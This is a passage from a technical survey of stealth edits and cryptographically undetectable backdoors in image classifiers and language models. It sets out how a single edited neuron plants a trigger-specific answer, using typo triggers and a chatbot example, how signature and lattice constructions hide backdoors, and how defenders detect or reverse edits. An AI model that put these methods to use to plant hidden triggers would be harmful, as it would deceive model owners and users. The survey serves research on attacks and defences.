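If α = 0 and δ = 1, and γ approaches 1, the bound in Theorem 1 approaches certainty for any fixed M and n, however small the dimension. The word "inevitability" in the title is based on this limit and the reachability condition. The result applies when the owner checks the model with a fixed set of inputs that does not depend on the attacker's random draw. The theorem does not bound the distinguishing advantage of a defender with white-box access.

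Such a defender can examine the neuron's weight vector, which is a multiple of x′. It therefore points in the direction of the trigger's features or, in a targeted attack, in the direction of the difference between the trigger's features and the target's. A defender who suspects a neuron can also search for an image that strongly activates it, which is how Sutton and colleagues find the triggers for their own detectors.

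The size of the neuron's weights could also reveal the backdoor. To move the score by Δ, the neuron's weight vector multiplied by its outgoing gain must have length 2Δ/((1 − γ)|x′|R), where R is the radius of the data's ball before rescaling. With the MNIST settings and a close match, this length is about 3,000/R, or 30 if R is 100. Whether a length of 30 stands out depends on the other neurons in the layer.

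Tyukin and colleagues noted in their 2020 paper that attacks on networks with smooth activation functions may need large Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) uses this constant to defend against backdoors. The method calculates an upper bound on the constant for each channel of an image network, using only the weights, and removes the channels with high bounds. Channels that reacted strongly to a trigger usually had high bounds.

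High-dimensional geometry weakens this clue, because a larger n allows a lower γ and so smaller weights. With δ = 1/3, a perfect match and 2,500 validation inputs, γ = 0.5 gives no guarantee in 200 dimensions. In 2,000 dimensions, it keeps the probability of failure below 10^−10, with weights one fifth as long as at γ = 0.9. Sutton and colleagues report that in their experience even a mildly disguised lock, a related device that disables a model unless a secret patch is present, is hard to find in the weights. They give no measurement of this and do not prove that an efficient test would fail.

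In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin discuss stealth attacks alongside a larger group of theorems on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that an unmodified classifier gets wrong. They say stealth attacks are possible because large networks have many redundant neurons and a replacement neuron can act almost independently of the rest. Limits on a network's sensitivity to its input are little help in judging this danger, because the attacker changes the parameters.

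The survey acknowledges a gap between the rigorous results and practical computation, but argues that broadly worded rules on AI reliability must take inevitability results into account. It cites the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their behaviour. Higham (2026) also asks, in a Royal Society blog post, what the law can reasonably demand of AI systems. The argument is stronger for adversarial examples than for stealth attacks. Some theorems on adversarial examples apply to any accurate classifier for certain kinds of data, so better security cannot prevent them. An owner with a fingerprint of the clean weights, however, can detect any stealth attack made afterwards.

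## One edited answer in a language model

An attacker can plant the same kind of neuron in a language model, where it responds to one prompt instead of one image. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, developed the method mainly for repairs. For example, a company may want to correct its model's wrong answer to one question without retraining the model or changing any other answer. The method does this by altering a few weights in one block of the network. Sutton and colleagues call this a stealth edit, or a stealth attack if an attacker secretly makes the same change to plant an answer.

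Text consists of discrete units, so an attacker cannot adjust a prompt gradually until its features match a randomly drawn target, as the attack on images requires. The attacker instead chooses the prompt first and uses its feature vector as the target, which guarantees that a matching input exists. The trigger's features are then not spread evenly over a sphere, as the theorem for images assumes, so the bound for language models has to hold for whatever distribution the features have.

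### How one row recognises one prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a feature vector for each token through a stack of blocks. The relevant blocks contain two weight matrices. Each row of the first matrix acts as a neuron by computing an inner product with the feature vector. The matching column of the second matrix determines what the block adds to the model's internal state when that neuron is active. A stealth edit replaces one row and its matching column. The new row activates the neuron on the feature vector at the end of the trigger prompt, and the new column steers the model towards the chosen answer.

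Just before the first matrix, a normalisation layer rescales every feature vector to the same length. The layer also stretches and shifts the result by fixed amounts, which the edit can undo, so we can treat all feature vectors as points on a sphere of radius 1. Let τ be the trigger's vector and φ(p) the vector of some other prompt p. The neuron activates if

⟨φ(p), τ⟩ ≥ 1 − θ,

where θ is a small margin. Without normalisation, a long vector that points only roughly towards τ could pass this test. On the sphere, the inner product reaches 1 only at τ itself. With the θ of 0.005 that Sutton and colleagues use, the neuron responds only to vectors within 5.7 degrees of τ, or equivalently within a distance of 0.1. GRACE, an earlier correction method, keeps a separate table of feature vectors and looks up whether a new one is close to any of them. On a sphere the two tests are equivalent, so the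 theory also applies to GRACE.

### A dimension based on pairs

Whether ordinary prompts fall within those 5.7 degrees depends on how the model spreads its features over the sphere. Sutton and colleagues measure this spread by an intrinsic dimension:

n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ).

Here x and y are independent draws from a distribution D of feature vectors, and δ is a threshold. n rises by one each time the probability of an inseparable pair halves.

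*Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced this definition for δ = 0 and proved that n = d for points spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball. For a given x, the ball of radius |x|/2 from the separation theorem fills a fraction (|x|/2)^d of the unit ball. The average of |x|^d over the unit ball is ½, so a pair is inseparable with probability 2^−(d+1).

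On a sphere, any two different points are separable at δ = 0, so n would be infinite for evenly spread points. The theorems for language models therefore use a slightly negative δ, which counts pairs of points that are close together. n then depends on δ as well as on the data. For example, points spread evenly over the unit sphere in 20-dimensional space have n ≈ 47 at δ = −0.02.

### Two bounds on accidental activation

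Theorem 2 of the 2024 paper covers a fixed trigger and random test prompts. Theorem 3 covers a fixed test prompt and a trigger that the attacker draws at random from a distribution of their choice. Both give the same bound:

P(activation) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2).

In Theorem 2, n is the intrinsic dimension of the test prompts' features, and in Theorem 3 it is the intrinsic dimension of the possible triggers' features. Both theorems use δ = 2θ(θ − 2), which is about −0.02 for θ = 0.005.

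The proof of Theorem 2 uses two independent random test prompts. If one prompt activates the neuron with probability p, both activate it with probability p². When both do, their feature vectors each lie within 5.7 degrees of τ, so they are at most 11.5 degrees apart, which is the condition ⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ. By definition, a random pair meets this condition with probability 2^−(1+n). So p² is at most 2^−(1+n), and taking the square root gives the bound.

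| Intrinsic dimension n | Bound on activation probability | Random tests for a 95% chance of a hit, if the bound is exact |
|---|---|---|
| 13.9 | 0.57% | about 520 |
| 16.7 | 0.22% | about 1,400 |
| 20 | 7 in 10,000 | about 4,300 |
| 50 | 2 in 100 million | about 142 million |

These test counts are minimums, because the true activation probability may be far below the bound. If the defender prepares the test set in advance, Theorem 3 bounds the activation probability for each prompt, and the sum of these bounds limits the chance that any prompt activates the neuron. With n = 50, that chance is at most about 2 percent for a million prompts. With n = 20, the sum exceeds 1 after about 1,450 prompts, so a larger test set might catch the edit.

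The square root weakens the bound in Theorem 2, but it is needed because the theorem covers every possible trigger, even one in the middle of the densest cluster of ordinary prompts. If the trigger instead comes from the same distribution as the tests, the definition directly gives an average activation probability of exactly 2^−(1+n), with n measured at δ = −θ. For n = 20, that is about one in 2 million, compared with the bound of 7 in 10,000.

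It is also hard to show that n is large. Sutton and colleagues estimated n from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, which form about 200 million pairs. If n is above about 27, we would expect fewer than one close pair among them. To observe even one at n = 50, we would need about 67 million prompts. Counting close pairs among N prompts cannot establish a bound much below 1/N. N direct tests of a single trigger would give about the same bound, but one count of close pairs covers all triggers at once.

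As with images, tests in any number of dimensions can also miss a trigger that lies far from them. The 2023 paper by Sutton and colleagues illustrates this with two balls of radius 1. Whatever the number of dimensions, a plane separates the balls completely if their centres are more than 2 apart, but even the best plane does little better than guessing if the centres are too close. The paper therefore defines a relative intrinsic dimension, in which x and y come from two different distributions. For a backdoor, these would be the defender's tests and the attacker's triggers.

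### Edits in three models

Sutton and colleagues tested two transformers, Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, and one selective state space model, Mamba 1.4B. The prompts came from two collections, one of factual statements to complete and one of factual questions. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the collection's answer, even if it was true.

For each collection, they made 1,000 edits, one at a time, at each of several depths in each model. An edit succeeded if the model's output started with the right token and contained the whole target answer. In the middle and later layers of all three models, almost no other prompt from the collection activated the new neuron. Edits in early layers were less selective, as expected from the lower intrinsic dimension there, and succeeded less often.

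To measure side effects, the researchers compared the model's perplexity before and after the edit. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to a text, and a ratio of 1 means the edit left it unchanged. The average ratio was 1.0007 for Llama 3 and 1.0008 for GPT-J. For ROME, an earlier method that changes a stored fact by altering a whole weight matrix, the ratios were 1.036 and 1.068. In later layers, most of the small change from the researchers' edit came from losing the neuron it replaced.

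Standard benchmarks were no better at revealing the edit. The researchers compared the original GPT-J with three edited versions and a version in which they had only set the replaced neuron to zero. All five had the same perplexity, to four decimal places, on a broad collection of texts. On a small science test, accuracy fell from 48.9 to 48.4 percent both in the edited versions and in the version with the neuron set to zero.

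The researchers also checked 1,000 edits per model against this broad collection, which was unrelated to the edited prompts. In Llama 3, none of the new neurons activated on any of 9,710 texts, which contained about 8 million tokens in total. GPT-J gave the same result on 8,640 texts, while in Mamba the average false-activation rate was about 0.016 percent. By the 3/N rule, zero activations in 9,710 texts limit the probability that any one neuron activates on a text to about 0.03 percent. Tokens from the same text are not independent tests, so N is the number of texts, although using the number of tokens would give a much lower limit.

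The stealth attacks used random triggers. In one hypothetical example, a customer service chatbot agrees to give away a car when the request contains a particular set of typing errors, but responds normally when the request is spelled correctly. In one set of attacks, the researchers added random typing errors to 500 prompts from each collection. In two others, they put an unexpected sentence in front of 300 prompts from each collection, either a random sentence from Wikipedia or a fixed sentence with random errors. Other random variants of the same prompt rarely activated the neuron in middle and later layers.

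These results depend partly on a filter that rejected any trigger whose neuron also responded to the clean prompt. The researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension from the remaining triggers. The filter is realistic because an attacker can do the same, but it excludes some of the cases most likely to expose the attack. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, also point out that earlier work on such edits tested random inputs and near-misses separately.

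The largest experiment used a single extra block, which Sutton and colleagues call a jet-pack, with one neuron for each of 10,000 corrections. Between 99.8 and 100 percent of the corrections worked. The table compares Theorem 2's guarantee for one neuron with the measured share of prompts that activated any of the 10,000 neurons.

| Model and layer | Wikipedia: guaranteed maximum | Wikipedia: measured | Other factual prompts: guaranteed maximum | Other factual prompts: measured |
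|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | 0.07% | 0 | 0.18% | 0.08% |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | 0.22% | 0 | 0.27% | 0.02% |
| Mamba 1.4B, layer 33 | 0.05% | 0 | 0.48% | 0.06% |

The edits were therefore far more selective than the theorem guarantees. If a neuron in Llama 3 had activated as often as the theorem allows, it would have responded to about 14 of the 19,500 Wikipedia prompts. Prompts that resemble the triggers came closer to the limit, so a defender who can guess the subject of a planted answer should test prompts on that subject.

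### Far fewer dimensions than coordinates

GPT-J represents each token by 4,096 numbers, but Sutton and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of only 16.7 in layer 18. The jet-pack raises even this figure by subtracting the average feature vector before normalising. In the feature space that GRACE uses, the same layer has an intrinsic dimension of 13.9. The guarantee of 0.07 percent for Llama 3, which also has 4,096 numbers per token, implies an intrinsic dimension of about 20. If the intrinsic dimension were 4,096, the bound would be about 10^−617.

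The intrinsic dimension was highest roughly halfway through the models, where edits also worked best. Other researchers have found a similar peak with a different estimator, which compares the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models, even though their layer widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026), every model had a peak in its middle layers, and some had another one later. These results make it unlikely that the low figures are an artefact of one definition, but the values can't be used in the formula of Theorem 2 because the estimator measures something else.

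Training seems to produce the peak. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports that untrained models lack it and that it is much smaller when a trained model processes random text. This supports Sutton and colleagues' suggestion that training contributes to how easily someone can edit or attack a model.

### Repair and attack

An owner who corrects one answer and an attacker who plants one both need a neuron that responds only to the chosen prompt. Sutton and colleagues therefore conclude that models that are easier to edit are also easier to attack, and that common normalisation layers increase the risk. In principle, a developer could make attacks harder by training a model to have a lower intrinsic dimension. But this would also make precise repairs harder, and it might damage the model, since *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction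 Phase* links the position of the peak in intrinsic dimension to the model's quality.

The extreme selectivity is more useful to an attacker than to someone correcting a model's mistake. The correction applies to a single prompt, so a customer who rephrases the question may get the old wrong answer again. Sutton and colleagues were aiming for precision and did not measure whether their edits carry over to other phrasings. An attacker knows the exact trigger, so the selectivity is a problem only if other people are supposed to set off the backdoor by accident. Backdoors that come from training often respond to looser triggers.

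A wider margin would let a correction cover more phrasings, but it quickly weakens the guarantee. At θ = 0.05, the neuron responds to vectors within 18 degrees of the trigger vector, and the guaranteed maximum rises to about 10 percent or more in most layers.

Watermarks made from such neurons have a similar drawback. Sutton and colleagues point out in their 2025 work on vision models that anyone with access to the weights can add their own watermark after training and then claim to own the model.

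### What "undetectable" covers

The introduction of the 2024 paper describes stealth attacks as "highly targeted and undetectable". Its theorems support this only for a defender who sends prompts and reads the answers, and only if the intrinsic dimension is high enough for the number of tests. Like the theorems for images, they do not cover a defender who reads the weights, and Sutton and colleagues report no experiment in which a detector inspects the weights.

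The published version of the edit would probably be easy to find that way. Its neuron must go from inactive to strongly active within a margin of 0.005, so the edit multiplies the result of the test by 10,000. In GPT-J, this makes the new row about 156 units long, before an adjustment for the layer's scaling factors. A defender who records neurons' values before the activation function would also notice the neuron after a few ordinary prompts, unless other neurons in the layer reach similar values. Its value is −9,950 if a prompt's features are perpendicular to the trigger's, and about −1,290 if the angle is 30 degrees. The activation function turns these values into almost exactly zero, so they do not affect the answer. An attacker might find a less conspicuous version, but the theorems do not show that one exists.

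Defenders can already detect related edits in the weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025) studied ROME and similar methods, assuming the defender has neither the original weights nor the prompt. They trained a model on 600 edited matrices to predict the planted answer from the altered matrix alone. Its predictions were correct for 96 percent of new edits in Llama 3 and 98 percent in GPT-J, though the defender had to know which matrix to examine.

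To undo an edit, Youssef and colleagues split the altered matrix into a sum of simple components, ordered by size, and removed the largest ones. This restored the original answer in up to 80 percent of cases in Llama 3 and GPT-J, but only 63 percent in Qwen 2.5. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) uses the same kind of decomposition to reverse chosen edits and keep most of the others. Neither method has a proven success rate on stealth edits. However, replacing one row also changes the matrix by a single component, and if the new row has length 156, the largest component of the new matrix must have size at least 156.

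A defender with a trusted reference can also learn what the edits were about. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses the difference between the weights before and after editing. For MEMIT, an extension of ROME to many facts, this difference has as many independent components as there are edited facts. The method then ranks a list of candidate subjects by how well their feature vectors match the difference.

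A defender who has found a stealth edit could rank candidate prompts in the same way, because the new row contains the direction of the trigger's features. The exact trigger is unlikely to be on the list if the attacker added random typing errors. But the clean version of the prompt is probably much closer to that direction than unrelated prompts are, even though it does not activate the neuron, so the defender could still use the ranking to identify the request the attacker targeted.

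## A hidden direction in random weights

The theorems on single neurons apply to defenders who test a model without reading its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues use cryptography against stronger defenders. They show how to protect the trigger of any model from a defender who chooses queries cleverly. They also show two ways to hide a backdoor from a defender who reads every weight, but only in shallow networks whose first layer is random.

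### A trigger that queries cannot find

In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can sign any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but cannot feasibly produce a valid one without the secret key.

In the first construction, the model contains the public key and a circuit that checks signatures. It reads part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the class the message specifies. Otherwise it outputs whatever the original model would. An attacker with the secret key can therefore control the answer to any input by changing at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of a signature.

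Queries cannot reveal this backdoor, because finding an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ would require forging a signature. The two models agree on every input without a valid signature. Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography needs at least this assumption.

The separation theorems require the defender's tests to be independent of the trigger. The signature result does not need this condition, so it holds even if the defender chooses each query based on earlier answers. Even reading the weights does not help the defender find a trigger, because the weights contain only the public key. The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.

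The checking circuit itself remains visible in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a four-layer version that they think looks more like a trained network, but could not prove it is undetectable.

Further training may not remove the circuit either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network of threshold units into one that computes the same function and never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method. The new network contains three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote of their outputs. A small change to any single weight affects at most one vote, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero everywhere. A defender who tried to train such a network would notice that its weights did not change.

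### Features that all change sign

The white-box constructions rely on honest training that draws some weights at random and leaves them alone. Random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, work this way. Each feature of an input x is

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where g is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers and b is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the output weights, which combine the features into a score. The sign of the score determines the class.

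The attacker picks a secret vector ω, the key, and draws each g so that ⟨g, ω⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. They trigger the backdoor by adding ω to the input. This shifts the angle in every cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, the feature is cos 36° = 0.81. If ⟨g, ω⟩ is 3.5, the triggered input gives 3.6 turns and a feature of −0.81.

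Because every feature changes sign, the score does too, whatever output weights training produces. The attack therefore works even if the client insists on a method that makes the output layer robust to small changes in the features. It can fail only for inputs whose score was already almost zero.

The key can be sparse, meaning that most of its coordinates are zero. For any whole number c, the theorem allows a key with d^(1/c) nonzero coordinates and length 2d^(1/(2c)). With d = 10,000 inputs and c = 2, the attacker changes 100 inputs, and the total change has length 20.

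### Why the half-integers are hard to notice

A test that separates backdoored models from honest ones would also separate the two kinds of weight vector. Given vectors of unknown origin, one could train an output layer on top of them and run the test on the resulting model. So no fast test can detect the backdoor unless a fast algorithm can tell vectors with a hidden half-integer pattern from normally distributed ones.

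With a key of length 20, the product ⟨g, ω⟩ for honest weights follows a bell curve with standard deviation 20. For backdoored weights, the product follows the same bell curve but occurs only near half-integers. Researchers call this distribution of weights "Gaussian pancakes" because the weight vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to the key (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*).

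The mean and variance along the key hardly change, so searching for a direction of unusual variance doesn't reveal it. To see the layers, a defender has to look almost exactly along the key. In a direction 2 degrees away, the layers overlap so much that their density differs from a smooth bell curve by about one part in 10,000. Even a defender who knew which 100 coordinates the key used would have a chance below 10^−140 of guessing a direction within 2 degrees of it.

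The proof has to exclude every fast algorithm, not just blind guessing. To do this, Goldwasser and colleagues use a problem called continuous learning with errors. A solver receives pairs (y, z), where y is a normal random vector, and has to tell whether the z values are random numbers between 0 and 1 or the fractional part of γ⟨y, s⟩ plus a little noise. Here s is a secret direction and γ is a known scale. In the second case, keeping only the vectors y for which z is close to ½ gives the backdoored weights.

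Bruna, Regev and their colleagues proved in 2021 that a fast solver would yield a fast quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A test that worked on random weights could therefore be used to solve this problem for even the hardest lattices, which makes the guarantee worst-case. The guarantee holds if at least one of two standard lattice problems is hard for quantum computers. According to Collins and colleagues, Vafa and others later proved a simpler reduction that starts from the ordinary, discrete version of learning with errors and needs only classical hardness.

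Collins and colleagues also tested the construction on small networks with up to 128 inputs, using ordinary scientific software. The key changed the predicted class of 87 percent of inputs in their main setting, and more than 99 percent with parameters closer to the theorem's. Without the key, the backdoored model was 68.8 percent accurate, compared with 68.4 percent for a model without the backdoor. None of six statistical tests on the weights and outputs detected the backdoor.

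These tests are weak evidence of undetectability. The tests on the weights examined the distribution of individual entries and the covariance, which the construction hardly changes in theory, and none of them was a lattice attack. Collins and colleagues warn that the sizes they used may be too small for the hardness assumption to be meaningful.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who obtains an input in both its original and its triggered form can subtract one from the other to get the key, then prove that the model has a backdoor. In a network without the backdoor, about 2 percent of the products ⟨g, ω⟩ would lie within 0.01 of a half-integer, whereas in the backdoored one nearly all of them can. Collins and colleagues add that if the key is used repeatedly, the same difference could appear many times in a log of inputs.

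### A direction with extra variance

The second white-box construction uses a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Honest training draws the m weight vectors g from a standard normal distribution, averages the neurons' outputs and compares the average with a threshold τ. The backdoored version draws them from a normal distribution with covariance

I + θvvᵀ.

Here I is the covariance of honest weights, v is a secret vector of length 1 with only k nonzero coordinates, and θ is the strength of the spike. An equivalent recipe is to draw an honest weight vector and add √θ·ξ·v, where ξ is another standard normal number. For any direction u of length 1, the variance of ⟨g, u⟩ is then

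1 + θ⟨u, v⟩².

Along v, the variance is 1 + θ. An ordinary input u of length 1 is almost perpendicular to v. In 10,000 dimensions, ⟨u, v⟩² is about 1/10,000, so the spike has practically no effect. The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding λv to an input x, which lines it up with v, the direction of extra variance. The products ⟨g, x + λv⟩ then spread out more. ReLU sets the negative products to zero, so a wider spread gives a higher average.

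If the products have standard deviation σ, the average is σ/√(2π), or 0.40 for an ordinary input. With θ = 0.4 and λ = 3, the trigger raises the variance of the products to about 1 + 9 × 1.4 = 13.6 and the average to 1.47. A threshold of 1 would separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones.

### What search finds and fast methods miss

To detect the spike, a defender has to solve a problem called Sparse PCA, a variant of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The defender has t weight vectors, one for each hidden neuron, and must decide whether their variance is unusually high along some unknown direction with k nonzero coordinates.

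With unlimited time, the defender can try every set of k coordinates and compute the largest variance within each. Up to constant factors, this works if θ is above √(k log d/t). The known fast methods need θ above roughly k√(log d/t), which is √k times higher. The table gives both thresholds for d = t = 10,000, using natural logarithms.

| Nonzero coordinates k | Sets to search | Search succeeds above θ ≈ | Known fast methods succeed above θ ≈ |
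|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 × 10^17 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 3 × 10^33 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 4 × 10^61 | 0.14 | 0.61 |

The simplest fast method measures the variance of each coordinate separately. With k = 20 and θ = 0.4, the spike raises the variance of the 20 secret coordinates from 1 to only about 1.02. A variance measured from 10,000 samples typically has an error of 0.014, and the largest of 10,000 such errors is about 0.05, so the increase is too small to identify the secret coordinates.

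An exhaustive search would succeed. It would eventually try the right set and measure a variance of about 1.4 along v, whereas in honest weights even the best of the 4 × 10^61 sets would reach only about 1.3 by chance. Ordinary PCA, which ignores sparsity, would work only if θ were above about 1.

Sparser keys make both the gap and the search smaller. For k = 5, a supercomputer could check all 8 × 10^17 sets. The hardness assumption concerns how the required computation grows with d, so it doesn't guarantee that the search is hard for a particular small network.

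### The planted clique assumption

Nobody has proved that fast methods must fail between the two thresholds. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), which extends the construction to trained image classifiers, explicitly assumes that they do. The main support for this assumption is a connection to the planted clique problem.

In the planted clique problem, a coin toss for each pair of n people decides whether they know each other. Someone may then have secretly introduced k of them to one another, creating a clique, in which everyone knows everyone else. The task is to tell whether this happened. With 10,000 people, coin tosses alone produce cliques of at most about 20, so an exhaustive search could recognise a planted clique of 50. The known polynomial-time methods need a clique of about √n, or 100. Choudhary and colleagues write that the problem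 is widely believed to be intractable for polynomial-time methods when k is below √n.

Goldwasser and colleagues use a reduction by Brennan and Bresler (2019) from planted clique to Sparse PCA. In outline, the acquaintances become a table of +1s and −1s, where a planted clique appears as a block of +1s in unknown rows and columns. The reduction replaces the entries with normally distributed random numbers, with a slightly higher mean inside the block, and then mixes the rows by a random rotation. The rotation doesn't change the distribution of pure noise, but it spreads the block's excess over all the rows in random proportions. Each row is then a vector of pure noise plus a random multiple of one sparse vector, so the rows follow the spiked distribution.

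A fast way to detect this backdoor would therefore give a fast way to detect planted cliques. A fast algorithm for planted clique would disprove the assumption behind the proof, but it would not automatically give defenders a detector, because the reduction turns graphs into weights, not the reverse. They would still need an algorithm for Sparse PCA itself.

The conjecture is also more modest than it may sound. Algorithms can find much smaller planted cliques in roughly n^(log n) steps, a number that grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. The conjecture is also about random graphs, whereas the lattice assumption behind the cosine construction is about the hardest cases of lattice problems.

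### What geometry does and what hardness does

In both white-box constructions, high-dimensional geometry keeps ordinary inputs from triggering the backdoor and gives the attacker an enormous number of directions to choose from. The ReLU construction depends on near-orthogonality in particular, because without it many clean inputs would pick up the extra variance.

High-dimensional geometry still leaves evidence in the weights. With k = 20 and θ = 0.4, an exhaustive search could find the spike, so the attacker is protected only by the amount of computation that search requires. The half-integer pattern is also detectable from a polynomial number of weight vectors, given unlimited computation. Below θ ≈ 0.14, the spike would be too weak for any test to find reliably, so hiding it would require no hardness assumption. The first layer planted by Bogdanov and colleagues is hidden in this stronger,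 statistical sense.

The signature backdoor hardly depends on geometry. It needs enough input bits to hold a signature, and its security comes from the difficulty of forging one. No property of the latent space matters, so a defender could not prevent the backdoor by training a model with a lower intrinsic dimension.

### A small advantage can add up

The ReLU construction falls short of the 2022 paper's own standard, which requires the defender's advantage to be negligible. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the advantage only tends to zero. The assumption that Choudhary and colleagues state also guarantees only that the advantage tends to zero.

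A simple test illustrates the difference. The defender squares all the weights and adds them up. With d = t = 10,000, the total for honest weights is 100 million on average, with a standard deviation of about 14,100. A spike of θ = 0.4 adds 4,000 on average, or 0.28 standard deviations. For a single model, this gives the defender an advantage of about 0.11, which is little better than guessing. But if the same trainer supplied 100 models, each with its own spike, the combined difference would be 2.8 standard deviations and the advantage about 0.84.

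The 2022 paper requires only that θ stay bounded as the network grows, but θ has to shrink for the backdoor to stay undetectable. If θ stayed constant while the number of neurons grew in proportion to d, the sum of squares would keep a constant advantage in detecting the backdoor. θ also has to shrink to stay below the fast-method threshold. If k = 20 at d = t = 10,000, and k keeps growing as the same power of d, that threshold falls from 0.61 to 0.33 at d = t = 1,000,000.

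### What the owner gains

An undetectable backdoor is a threat only if its owner can do something others cannot. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, for the cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the owner. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

If someone shifts an input by a distance r in any direction, the correlation between its old and new honest features is exp(−2π²r²). At r = 1, this is about three in a billion, so the network's outputs on the original and shifted inputs are nearly unrelated, and the class changes about half the time. An outsider can therefore try a few random shifts and keep one that works. In the experiments by Collins and colleagues, a random false key changed the class in 49 percent of cases. The outsider's shifts can even be smaller than the real key, which always has a length of at least 2. The owner's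 remaining advantage is that the key works on the first attempt, on almost every input, without any queries.

Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their triggers need far smaller changes to the input than natural adversarial examples do, and they put the size of the natural changes at about √d. That figure comes from theorems that give an upper limit on how far a typical input can be from the boundary between two classes, so much smaller changes can be enough to fool a particular network.

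The ReLU construction has a similar problem. Its average output depends mostly on the length of the input, and adding λv makes the input longer. With λ = 3, the triggered input would score 1.26 in an honest network, which is also above the threshold of 1. To match the backdoor's score of 1.47, an outsider could add a vector of length 3.55 in almost any direction. In general, the owner's change is shorter by a factor of √(1 + θ), and θ must be small for the backdoor to stay hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise this construction.

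Both white-box results are therefore better evidence about detection than about practical attacks. Neither shows that the planted pattern would survive further training of the random layer.

### Obfuscated models and triggers that nobody can elicit

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) removes the restriction to shallow networks by changing what counts as an honest model. The paper assumes that the developer trains a network by any method and obfuscates it before release, for example to protect trade secrets or private training data. The obfuscation converts the network into a Boolean circuit, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network.

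The scrambling has to provide indistinguishability obfuscation. This means that if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no fast algorithm can tell which one a scrambled version came from. This guarantee does not directly hide a backdoor, because a backdoored model and a clean one compute different functions.

Cryptographers usually bridge this kind of gap by adding to the clean model a lock that no input can open. The lock doesn't change the model's answers, so the obfuscation hides its presence. A pseudorandom generator, a separate cryptographic tool, can then make a lock that some input can open look the same as one that none can.

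Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, if such obfuscation and one-way functions exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor in any network released in this way. A defender cannot detect the backdoor even by reading all the weights, and cannot copy it from examples. A prompt has no unimportant final digits to hold a signature, so they extend the idea to language models with steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

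The theorem requires even the clean models to contain obfuscated circuits, so it does not cover a buyer who refuses obfuscated models. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this requirement makes the clean models contrived, and that the known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient for practical use.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) pursue a weaker goal for transformers, the networks behind most language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, their method builds cryptographic functions into the weights so that no polynomial-time defender can elicit the planted behaviour, even with white-box access. The method does not make the backdoored model indistinguishable from a clean one, so a defender might find the added circuits and reject the model, as with the signature backdoor. However, testing the model before release would not bring out the planted behaviour.

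## Hidden directions in pretrained image classifiers

In the random networks that Goldwasser and colleagues studied, clean weights follow a known normal distribution, so "indistinguishable from clean" has a clear meaning. A pretrained image classifier gets its weights from training on images, and nobody can write down the distribution of weights that this training produces. Anyone extending the proof to trained networks therefore has to choose what to compare the backdoored model with.

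Two papers from May 2026 compare backdoored models with different kinds of clean models. Choudhary and colleagues create an artificial set of clean models by adding random noise to the original weights, and prove that telling these from backdoored models is as hard as Sparse PCA. Eggen and colleagues compare the backdoored model with the weights that ordinary training would have produced, and conjecture that no practical test can tell the two apart.

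### A clean reference made of noise

The attack of Choudhary and colleagues changes only the fully connected layers at the end of a classifier, where each neuron takes an inner product with all the features of the previous layer. Let w be the original weight vector of an altered neuron with d inputs. The proof compares two versions of it:

noisy reference: w + η

backdoored model: w + η + ξs

Here η is Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every coordinate. The secret direction s has k nonzero coordinates and is the same for all altered neurons in a layer. The strength ξ is random, with variance σ², and differs from neuron to neuron. The trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image that shifts the image's features along s.

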